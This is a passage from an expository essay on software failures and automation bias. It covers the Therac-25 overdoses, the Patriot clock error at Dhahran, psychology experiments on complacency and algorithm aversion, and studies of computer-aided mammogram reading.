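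In September 1985 a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a device to measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulators asked for the same device in November. They also wanted any dose malfunction to end the treatment, so that an operator could not resume it by pressing P. AECL reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three and did not install the device.

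### Two years of correction

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| First known overdose | 3 June 1985 |
| First credible warning | Later that month, when Still rang AECL |
| Repair of the wrong cause | September 1985 |
| Recognition | April 1986, when AECL reproduced the overdose |
| Temporary measure | 15 April 1986 |
| End of routine use | February 1987 |
| Repair | Summer 1987 |
| Redress | Out-of-court settlements with some of the patients and families |

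AECL took ten months to accept that its machine could overdose a patient, and four more patients received overdoses in that time. Still had asked a specific question and was in a position to know, and AECL could have tested the machine. The company apparently had no procedure for following up such reports. When it learned of the Marietta patient's lawsuit in November 1985, it again did not investigate.

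After Hager's discovery, the defect was recognized quickly but fixed slowly. On 15 April 1986 AECL wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch beneath it. The letter did not mention overdoses. On 2 May the FDA objected that AECL had explained neither the defect nor the danger, and ordered it to send a new letter and produce a plan of corrections.

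AECL sent its first plan in June. The FDA asked for more detail on the software and a proper test plan, and AECL admitted that it had never had a single test plan for the software. Similar exchanges continued for months. In January 1987, while hospitals were still waiting for the changes, the second Yakima patient received his overdose. AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the planned changes would have prevented the overdose.

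Until the new accident, the FDA had mostly asked AECL to correct known faults. Afterwards, one of the agency's directors wrote that he was "not convinced that there are not other software glitches" that could injure someone, and that his staff could not possibly find them all. On 10 February the FDA asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine. It also insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable.

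The final plan, in July 1987, included that interlock and the independent position device the Hamilton consultant had wanted in 1985. It also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, regardless of the software. Some hospitals had already fitted their own safety hardware, including an interlock in Vancouver that AECL had called redundant. The users had also formed a group, and at a meeting in March 1987 they, AECL and the regulators agreed in one day on a list of changes.

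McCarthy's account of how errors are corrected fits each of the two faults well, since each took only a few lines of code to fix. But fixing the first left the second in place, and Leveson and Turner warned that there is "always another software bug". The Therac-25 became much safer when AECL stopped relying on its software to be correct.

The regulators' slowness is partly defensible. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients before its first known accident, and many of them needed radiation to survive. Shutting down every Therac-25 in 1985 would have delayed treatment. This doesn't excuse AECL for telling hospitals that there had been no other accidents. A hospital that knew about the Hamilton accident could have weighed the risk for itself or plugged its treatment-room camera back in.

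### Standards for medical software

The FDA had let the Therac-25 on to the market through pre-market notification, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The law then required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. Government auditors estimated in 1989 that the FDA heard of fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report too.

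Rules about how companies write the software came later, in 1997, when the FDA began requiring makers of most medical devices to plan, review and test their designs, including software, and to keep records. In guidance issued in 2002, the agency explained why changes to a program need as much testing as the original. It attributed 242 of the 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software. In 192 of those 242 recalls, or 79 per cent, the fault came from a change made after the product went on sale.

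The main international standard for medical software, IEC 62304, dates from 2006, about twenty years after the accidents. It sorts software into three classes by how badly a failure could hurt someone, and requires the most careful work where the result could be death or serious injury. Under the original version, developers choosing a class had to assume that the software would fail. AECL had assumed nearly the opposite with its probability of 10⁻¹¹. Developers could move a program into a lower class by adding hardware that made its failures less dangerous, which gave companies a reason to keep the kind of interlock that AECL had removed.

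Leveson (2017) argued that nearly all such standards concentrate on whether a program meets its requirements, although most accidents involving software happen because the requirements were wrong. Her argument, based on thirty years of accident reports, is the same as Smith's objection to proofs of correctness. The Therac-25 is an exception, since both known faults were coding errors. She also thought the FDA's regulation of medical software had become weak again after its impressive response in 1987, and that the agency put more effort into collecting accident reports than into preventing accidents.

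Her preferred model was the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the loss of the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. The programme accepts only verifiable evidence, so it excludes estimates of the likelihood of future failure. The Navy had been losing a submarine about every three years, and in the next 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. The Navy also made other changes in that time, so it is unclear from the record how much this rule contributed.

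### New York, 2005

An accident at St Vincent's Hospital in Manhattan shows how widely the lesson had spread. Walt Bogdanich of the *New York Times* reconstructed it in January 2010. The patient, Scott Jerome-Parks, had tongue cancer and was treated with an accelerator whose movable metal leaves shape the beam to hit the tumour and spare the surrounding tissue.

In March 2005 a hospital physicist was revising a patient's treatment plan when the software crashed several times. The revised plan reached the radiation machine without instructions for the metal leaves that shape the beam. For three days the machine treated him with the leaves wide open, giving him about seven times the intended dose. He died in 2007. The control room screen showed that the leaves were open, but nobody noticed. The physicist found the error after the third treatment, when she ran a test that the hospital should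 have run before the first. Hospital officials told state investigators that such crashes were not uncommon.

Some of this resembles what happened at Tyler. The staff had become used to software that failed without hurting anyone, and the machine would deliver a dangerous dose without an independent check. But the hospital recognised its error in three days because it had a routine test, whereas AECL had taken ten months. An interlock was also harder to design for the leaves than for the Therac-25's turntable. No patient should receive a beam with the turntable in the mirror position, but some treatments need the leaves open, so a safety device would have to compare their position with the doctor's plan.

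The maker, Varian, later issued software with an added safeguard, and state officials warned other hospitals to be careful. Bogdanich reported that on the day of that warning, a Brooklyn hospital gave a breast-cancer patient the first of 27 overdoses, with a filter missing from the beam. Leveson (2017) wrote that many more such accidents had followed. In some, she noted, the operators could not see or react to the error messages, and investigators then blamed the operators.

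### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97. A Patriot battery was protecting the nearby air base, but no Patriots were fired. The GAO, which audits for Congress, explained why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

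The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe. It expected crews to move the equipment often to avoid detection and to run it for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in one place and ran for days, and they faced Scuds, which flew more than twice as fast as the targets the system was designed for.

When the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be a moment later. It then examined only a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the computer treated it as a Scud and kept tracking it; otherwise, it had nothing to track. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time, and the computer's value for the time was wrong.

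The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 never ends, just as one third never ends in decimal:

$$0.1 = 0.00011001100110011001100110011\ldots_2$$

The computer's registers, where it did its arithmetic, were only 24 bits long, so it had to cut the number off. Keeping 23 places after the point reproduces GAO's figures. The part that is lost amounts to about 0.000000095 seconds for each tick of the clock. After 100 hours there had been 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks, so the total error was

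$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}.$$

A third of a second matters because of the Scud's speed. GAO calculated how far the range gate moved:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error, in seconds | Shift of the range gate, in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

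Army officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent of the range gate, which happened after about 20 hours. At Dhahran the shift was five times that. (The distances in the table imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere in its report, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too much.)

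The computer needed only the time between two radar detections, so if both times were slow by the same third of a second, the error should have cancelled out. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 why it did not. Programmers had earlier added a more accurate way of converting the time, but had not put it everywhere it was needed. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the old rounding error no longer cancelled out.

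### Two weeks of warning

American commanders had decided not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of running.

The office confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February, only five days later. But its officials assumed that the Israeli experience was unusual and that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They did not work out how long a Patriot could run before it failed. The sum is simple. The shift grows in proportion to time, so if it is 20 per cent after 8 hours, it will be

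$$\frac{50}{20} \times 8 = 20 \text{ hours}$$

before it reaches 50 per cent.

In a message on 21 February, the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them that new software was on its way. It did not define "very long". The battery at Dhahran must have begun its last continuous run at about that time, since by the evening of the 25th it had been on for over 100 hours. The new software arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in a war.

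The crew could have fixed the problem temporarily without waiting for corrected software. Turning the system off and on again took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. A message telling crews to restart at least every few hours would probably have kept the range gate on target, even if no one in Saudi Arabia understood the arithmetic behind the error. It is less certain that this would have saved the soldiers, because Theodore Postol of MIT and other critics later argued that Patriots destroyed few of the Scuds they were fired at.

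This was an omission error. The computer showed the crew no target, and an empty range gate looks the same whether there is no missile or the radar is searching the wrong place. This is brittleness in McCarthy's sense, and the crew probably could not have detected it. The officials in Huntsville had better evidence, but they put too much trust in their own assumption about how crews used the system, which they could have tested by asking the crews.

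### What delayed the corrections

The Army accepted the Israeli evidence within days, while AECL resisted evidence from patients for ten months. Differences in the evidence partly explain this. The Israelis supplied a recording that engineers could analyse, and the error it showed grew steadily and appeared every time. AECL received reports of burns that might have had other causes, and its engineers could not reproduce the faults. The Therac-25 kept no detailed record of what its software had done, and the Marietta clinic had disabled the printout of treatment data.

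Incentives mattered too. The Army's own soldiers were under the missiles, so it gained nothing by denying the error. AECL risked lawsuits and lost sales if it admitted one. Each hospital saw one strange injury and asked AECL, the only organisation that had heard from all of them, whether there had been others. The error was recognised when Hager could reproduce the overdose on demand, because AECL could then no longer tell him it was impossible.

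With the Patriot, the delay came after the error was recognised. The people in Alabama who knew about it sent a message to those in Saudi Arabia who could restart the system, but the message left out how long the system could safely run between restarts. New software reached the front fifteen days after the first data, which is fast by the standards of most organisations but was too slow for a battery that could lose the ability to track incoming missiles after less than a day of continuous running.

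## Experiments on why people accept wrong computer advice

The staff who ran the Therac-25 were supervising a machine that nearly always worked. Two years before its first known overdose, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are bad at supervising such machines. She wrote mostly about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument applies to anyone who has to watch a program and step in when it goes wrong.

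A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is usually left to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Taking over from a computer requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, but after a long time watching a computer he may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner does. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment, which manual operators used to get by coming in up to half an hour before their shift. He needs more skill than usual because he has to take over when something has gone wrong.

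Vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even an alert operator may be unable to check the computer's decisions. Companies install a computer because it can weigh more information than a person can, and do it faster. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and someone whose judgment wasn't good enough to make the decision may not be able to judge the result either.

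Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. She also reported a worry that the systems of the time relied on manual skills that later operators might lack, since many of the people monitoring them had once done the work by hand. Her remedies included letting operators run the process themselves for a short part of each shift. She also wanted automatic systems to fail in obvious ways, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide the fault until nobody can control it.

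Her short paper based its argument on other people's studies, and not all of its evidence suggested overtrust. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to her own profession, which tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability. According to the paper, few of the profession's usual remedies, such as training and procedures, would work without that variation.

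### Steady and changing reliability

Psychologists call it complacency when someone monitors a machine less than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first experimental evidence of complacency's effect on performance. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had already described what appears to be the same experiment.

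Twenty-four adults did three jobs at once on a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised a program that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge drifted out of place. The program usually detected and corrected the fault. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. The participants knew the program was not completely reliable.

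For half the participants, the program's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of every 16 faults for some of them and 9 of every 16 for the others. For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes, so both halves faced the same number of missed faults on average.

After about 20 minutes, the people with the steady program were doing much worse than those whose program kept changing. They caught about 33 per cent of the faults that the program missed, compared with 82 per cent for the other group. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the program off. The group that had used the steady program improved but never caught up.

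People whose program steadily caught 9 faults in 16 were no more alert than those whose program steadily caught 14. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected steadiness to matter because the psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people form a fixed view of a thing early and stop re-examining it if it keeps behaving the same way. Their result suggests that even a poor program can make its users less watchful if it is consistently poor. But only about six people used each of these programs, so the experimenters could easily have missed a real difference between the two groups.

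When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught the program's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was steady, which suggests that divided attention was the main cause. The experimenters had also told participants to focus on the other two jobs, so the people who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. The psychologist Neville Moray later objected that missing a fault doesn't prove complacency, because someone with three jobs has to ignore each of them some of the time, and even an ideal schedule of checks will miss a few faults. An experimenter has to show that people looked less often than they should have.

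### The false engine fire

Professional pilots made similar errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tested 25 airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. In a simulator, the automation sometimes failed to properly carry out an instruction such as a change of altitude or heading, and the pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures. The computer also displayed a false message that an engine was on fire, although the other indicators showed no fire. Every pilot who received the message eventually shut the engine down.

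About two-thirds of the pilots later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. This matters for McCarthy's prediction because people can correct a program only if they notice that other evidence contradicted it, and pilots who remember evidence that agreed with the computer see no error to report.

The engine shutdowns are weaker evidence of overtrust than they look. Airlines train pilots to respond promptly to fire warnings, because a pilot who waits to confirm a real fire may lose the aircraft. Obeying every such message could be a sensible rule that fails in rare cases. The routine failures are harder to excuse, because the pilots only had to look at their instruments to see that the aircraft was not doing what they had asked.

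Mosier and colleagues also told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. The same research group later found that accountability did reduce errors among students. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible that telling them they are accountable has little effect.

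### What an imperfect aid gains and loses

Neither experiment shows whether people would have done better with no aid. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made that comparison in a study published in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half of them had a program that announced events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the program missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the program could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

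| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the computer aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) argued that the gap in performance should cause alarm about modern cockpits.

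The last row of the table shows that the aid added about 11 correct responses and prevented about 6, so its users still made about 5 more than they would have without it. A person can therefore show automation bias and still be better off with the program. This doesn't settle whether an airline should install such an aid, because the experiment counted every event equally, and on a real flight one missed warning can matter more than many prompt responses.

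On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was about 94 per cent. They still followed it more than they should have, so telling people that a program is unreliable may not be enough to make them check it.

### Why they did not check

People may follow a computer's wrong instruction because they never look at the gauges, or because they look but give the computer more weight. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer reported that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, each stating how often the computer and the gauges were right.

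The scenario resembled an earlier NASA simulation, in which three-quarters of the crews with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper one. The students showed no such tendency to follow the computer, averaging 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). They usually chose whichever source was more reliable and split evenly when the two were equally reliable. Another 69 students, given a similar story about a car, averaged −0.01.

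Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't check, and that they don't generally defer to computers as such. This is the best evidence against deference as the main cause, but it comes from students who were imagining an emergency and could see the percentages. In the aircraft story, many students leaned towards the computer and many others towards the gauges, a split that doesn't show in the average.

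Later experiments have shown that failing to check explains only some cases. Some people who followed a false diagnosis in a simulated plant had called up every reading they needed to reject it. They had either discounted the readings or looked at them without taking them in. A rule that requires staff to open the right screen before they accept a program's advice would not prevent either error.

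Sharing responsibility with the program may also make people less careful. In the experiment with 80 students, those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they answered the questionnaire after the task, so some may have given this answer to explain their errors to themselves.

One might expect a second person to help. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, and told both members of each pair to monitor the system. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and the pairs did no better than the people working alone. A second pair of eyes adds little if each person assumes that the other, or the computer, is watching. (The second student also had multiplication problems to do, as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties.)

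### An aid that is right 99 times in 100

The programs in these experiments failed often so that researchers could measure people's responses within an hour or two. Useful programs in the workplace fail much less often, and their users learn about the errors slowly.

Suppose a clerk handles 20 cases a day with a program that is right 99 times in 100, and its errors fall at random. In a five-day week the program makes one error on average. The chance that it makes none at all in *n* cases is

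$$0.99^{n},$$

which is 37 per cent for her first week. She will see an error only if she checks the right case. If she checks one case in ten, and a check reveals an error eight times in ten, the chance that any given case will show her an error is

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.0008,$$

or one in 1,250. At 20 cases a day, she will find her first error after about three months on average. By then the program will have made 12 or 13 errors and she will have acted on nearly all of them. If she judges the program by the errors she has found, she will think it is right 99.92 per cent of the time. She will probably then check even less, and find even fewer errors.

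Checking also takes time. If each check takes a minute, she spends an average of 125 minutes for each error she finds. That is worthwhile if an error would take her longer than that to put right. But she may lose no time at all if the error affects a stranger who cannot complain to her.

Disagreeing with the program won't necessarily help her. Suppose each case has a yes-or-no answer, she gets nine in ten right on her own, and her mistakes have nothing to do with the program's. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the program is

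$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.10}{0.99 \times 0.10 + 0.01 \times 0.90} = \frac{11}{12}.$$

If the computer is usually right, a clerk who always accepts its answer will make far fewer mistakes than one who always insists on her own, but she will never catch the computer's errors. To recognise them, she needs further evidence, such as the original documents.

Real errors aren't spread randomly across cases, which makes experience an even worse guide to a program's reliability. A program could always be right on ordinary cases, which make up 95 per cent of its work, and right only four times in five on the rest. It would be right 99 times in 100 overall, but someone who used it only on ordinary cases could use it for years without seeing it fail.

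*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how quickly good experience can make a person careless. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, which he said was "not a recommended use". A few weeks later, a driver ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel and died in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot.

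### Teaching people with failures

If users rarely see a program make errors at work, trainers can show them some beforehand. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 people who operated a simulated plant. A program raised an alarm when something broke and then diagnosed the fault. During training, some participants experienced faults that triggered no alarm. The experimenters merely warned the others that this might happen.

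People who had experienced silent alarms relied less on the alarm afterwards and missed fewer faults, but they were just as careless about the program's diagnoses and as likely to follow a wrong one. If people generally don't apply what they learn from one kind of failure to other parts of the same program, trainers need to demonstrate every kind that matters, and they can't demonstrate those that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge had made the same point about simulators and recommended that trainers also teach general strategies for solving problems.

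In a related experiment with the same kind of plant, some people experienced wrong diagnoses during training. They checked the program's later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could fail, but they still did not check everything they needed to. The training therefore reduced the risk of a commission error but did not remove it.

A warning can work without a demonstration, but only if it is specific. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, students given the usual instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Ordering students to verify everything reduced the average to 3.31, a drop that could have been chance, and an on-screen reminder to "verify" made no difference. Explaining automation bias and the errors it causes lowered the average to 2.59, which is still 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. None of these measures reduced omission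 errors.

People also learn from failures that happen during the work itself. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a program before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they had met. They found that failures affected people more strongly than good experience did. This gives some support to McCarthy's prediction, although only people who notice a failure can learn from it.

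Bainbridge advised against deliberately making a program fail at work to keep staff alert, because operators would stop trusting the program. She cited a study in which people with a computer aid performed worse because they still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

### After a visible mistake

People who see a program make mistakes often trust it too little afterward. In a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, students judged whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, and a program also gave an answer for each picture. The students considered the program trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

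An explanation of why the program might make mistakes restored the students' trust, but it also made them rely on the program more even when this was not warranted. The explanation made the errors seem understandable, and the students apparently took that as a reason to trust the program's other answers. The result therefore does not clearly support Buchanan's view of explanations.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reaction "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In one of their tasks, people used business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Participants then chose whether to bet on the model's next predictions or their own. Most participants who had not seen the model make predictions bet on it, but only about a quarter of those who had seen its predictions, including its mistakes,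 did so.

Participants abandoned the model even after seeing it outperform them. Across the studies with this task, people's predictions contained 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's, so participants who bet on themselves were giving up money. Many seem to have expected that a person could learn from mistakes or spot exceptions, and to have treated each of the model's mistakes as proof that the model could not.

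In later experiments, the same researchers let people adjust the model's predictions slightly, and many more chose to use it. People were nearly as willing to use the model when they could change a prediction only a little as when they could change it a lot. Perhaps they wanted some say in the result. Limiting the changes also protected the model's accuracy, since people who can change a prediction freely may make it worse.

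These findings fit McCarthy's word "rudely" well. People who see a program make an error quickly lose trust in it, often more than they should. But Dietvorst and colleagues told participants the correct answer after every prediction. Few people get that feedback at work, and those who never learn the correct answer can't react to the program's mistakes.

### "Robophobia"

The law professor Andrew Keane Woods regards distrust of machines as the neglected problem. *Robophobia*, his 2022 article, argued that an algorithm, whatever its flaws, should be judged by whether it does better than the current method. Woods thought that people routinely fail to make this comparison, and that they tolerate great risk from each other but demand near perfection from machines.

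Woods's best evidence comes from medicine. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl showed that simple statistical formulas often predicted patients' behaviour better than doctors did. Large reviews have since confirmed this, including one published in 2000 in which the experts clearly did better in only about eight of 136 comparisons. Yet doctors still prefer their own intuition, and Woods cites studies in which patients chose a human provider even after hearing that a machine was more effective. British hospitals neglected de Dombal's program for abdominal pain in a similar way.

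Cars are a weaker example. Woods used Tesla's figures to argue that its cars went about seven times as far between accidents with Autopilot on (3.34 million miles) as cars in the United States generally (492,000 miles). But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average car. Tesla and the government also count accidents differently. And a human driver was supposed to be watching the road the whole time, so the figures measure the safety of the driver and the program together.

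Woods also complained that the public overreacted when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian near Phoenix in 2018, but the crash itself involved too much trust in a machine. Arizona's governor stopped Uber's tests, but did nothing comparable about the more than 1,000 people whom human drivers killed on the state's roads that year. Woods mentioned early police statements that no driver could have avoided the crash. Federal investigators later found that the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The test driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at her phone. The investigators criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its test drivers.

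He acknowledged that people sometimes rely too much on machines, even ones they initially distrusted, which is a good answer to critics who say he ignores such cases. His list of examples is less careful, ranging from doctors' doubts about statistical models to vandals in Philadelphia who dismembered a hitchhiking robot. He admitted that different concerns probably lay behind them, so the number of examples is little evidence of how common any one bias is.

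Much of the conflict between Woods and the research on automation bias disappears because they address different decisions. Most of Woods's evidence about medicine concerns whether to adopt a program, while the experiments show that people check a program too little once it is in use. The same person or hospital can make both mistakes, for example by resisting a good program for ten years, then installing it and no longer checking its output.

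Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether people initially accept a computer's advice. In a 2019 study, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Experts were less willing to take the algorithm's advice. The participants had mostly not seen the algorithm fail, which may explain why they behaved so differently from the people Dietvorst and colleagues studied, who had seen an algorithm make mistakes.

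Whether distrust or overtrust does more harm overall is an open question. Woods is right that the harm from unused programs is easy to overlook. If a hospital declines to use a program that would have caught a disease, the patient has no reason to blame that decision and nobody opens an inquiry. But Woods argues from average performance, which is no guide to what a user should do with a particular wrong answer. A program that outperforms people overall can be worth using and still need someone to catch its errors.

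### How robust the findings are

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who had each run several of these experiments, reviewed the field in 2010. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both problems occur in experts as well as novices, and that working in a team does not prevent them. It also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is correct in that no known training eliminates the bias, but training can reduce it. Explaining the bias to Skitka's students cut their commission errors by about a third.

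In a 2012 review of health-care studies, Kate Goddard and colleagues estimated that wrong advice from a program raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. This effect is much smaller than the laboratory figures might suggest. The studies used different programs and tasks, so the average is only a rough guide to the effect in any one of them.

Researchers disagree about whether people accept wrong advice only when they are busy with something else. Parasuraman and Manzey thought that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, as they did in the 1993 experiment. In 2017 David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the medical evidence and found automation bias in people who had only one task. They suggested that the bias depends on how much mental effort it takes to verify the advice, which would explain both results. Glancing at a gauge takes almost no effort, so people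 with nothing else to do will check it. Verifying a prescription or a diagnosis may require a doctor to look up several facts and reason from them, which can take enough effort to discourage her even when she isn't busy.

These experiments probably exaggerate some effects, because most participants were students earning course credit who lost nothing if their simulated aircraft went off course. They probably understate others, because the programs failed many times an hour. Parasuraman and colleagues expected that complacency could be a problem even with automation between 99 and 100 per cent reliable. None of the experiments followed people for the months or years it might take them to notice that such a reliable program had gone wrong.

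More recent work has studied AI systems. In 2025, Giulia Romeo and Daniela Conti reviewed 35 studies and found that automation bias depended on expertise, knowledge of AI and the effort of checking, as well as on overtrust and limited attention. They warned that explanations meant to prevent the bias can strengthen it if they are too technical or misleading, especially for less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

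## Computer aids for mammograms and sepsis, 1998 to 2026

In the 2000s, most American radiologists began reading mammograms with a program that pointed out suspicious spots, while cancer registries recorded which women turned out to have the disease. Together, these readings and records provided far more evidence about automation bias than any laboratory experiment. In the following decade, hundreds of hospitals installed a program that warned of sepsis. Both programs did less good than their buyers believed, but this became clear only when outside researchers studied thousands of patients' records.

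### Marks on a mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Radiologists check it for specks of calcium and faint white patches. They miss some cancers because the signs are subtle and nearly all the women screened are healthy.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) searched the image for similar patterns and put a mark on each one it found. The radiologist was meant to use the marks in a fixed order:

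1. She read the mammogram without the program and reached her own view.
2. She switched on the marks and looked again at each marked spot.
3. She decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. If she had been suspicious of a spot in step 1, she was not to drop the suspicion because the program had left it unmarked.

Used this way, the program could add cancers and false alarms to her own findings but could not take any cancers away.

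*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a test of a detection program on 120 women's mammograms. The program made 340 marks, most of them not on a cancer, and marked 73 of the 89 women who did not have cancer. The other 31 had interval cancers, which are found between screenings after an all-clear, and the program marked the right place in 16 of them. Nineteen radiologists recognised cancer in 42 per cent of their readings of the women with cancer when they used the program and 32 per cent when they did not, but they also recalled more healthy women when using it.

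Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, calculated that, on the most optimistic view of computer-aided detection, the program would reveal one cancer that the radiologist had missed for every 1,000 women in ordinary screening. The radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it.

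### Approval and payment

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. Three years later, radiologists were using it for less than 5 per cent of screening mammograms. Then Congress required Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, to cover it, and higher payments began in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74 per cent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In registries covering several states, the figure for all women reached 83 per cent by 2012.

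Medicare paid about $7 extra for each examination and many private insurers paid over $20, which came to more than $400 million a year. The evidence had hardly changed between 2001 and 2008, so these payments probably explain most of the growth. Early studies had mainly shown that the program could mark cancers on selected mammograms, not that radiologists in ordinary clinics found more cancers with it.

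### The studies that changed minds

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published the first large test of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary clinics in April 2007. They studied 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 sites between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the sites adopted CAD during that time. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly clear, fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent after those sites adopted CAD, or about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that biopsies rose by 19.7 per cent while the rate of cancer detection stayed the same. Some of the researchers had ties to companies in the CAD business, including R2, which made the first approved program, so they had no obvious motive to find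 against CAD.

An editorial quoted in MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* called this analysis the most comprehensive so far and its results surprising. But supporters of CAD reasonably objected that only seven sites had used the program, that their radiologists were still learning it, and that they were reading film, which clinics were about to replace with digital images.

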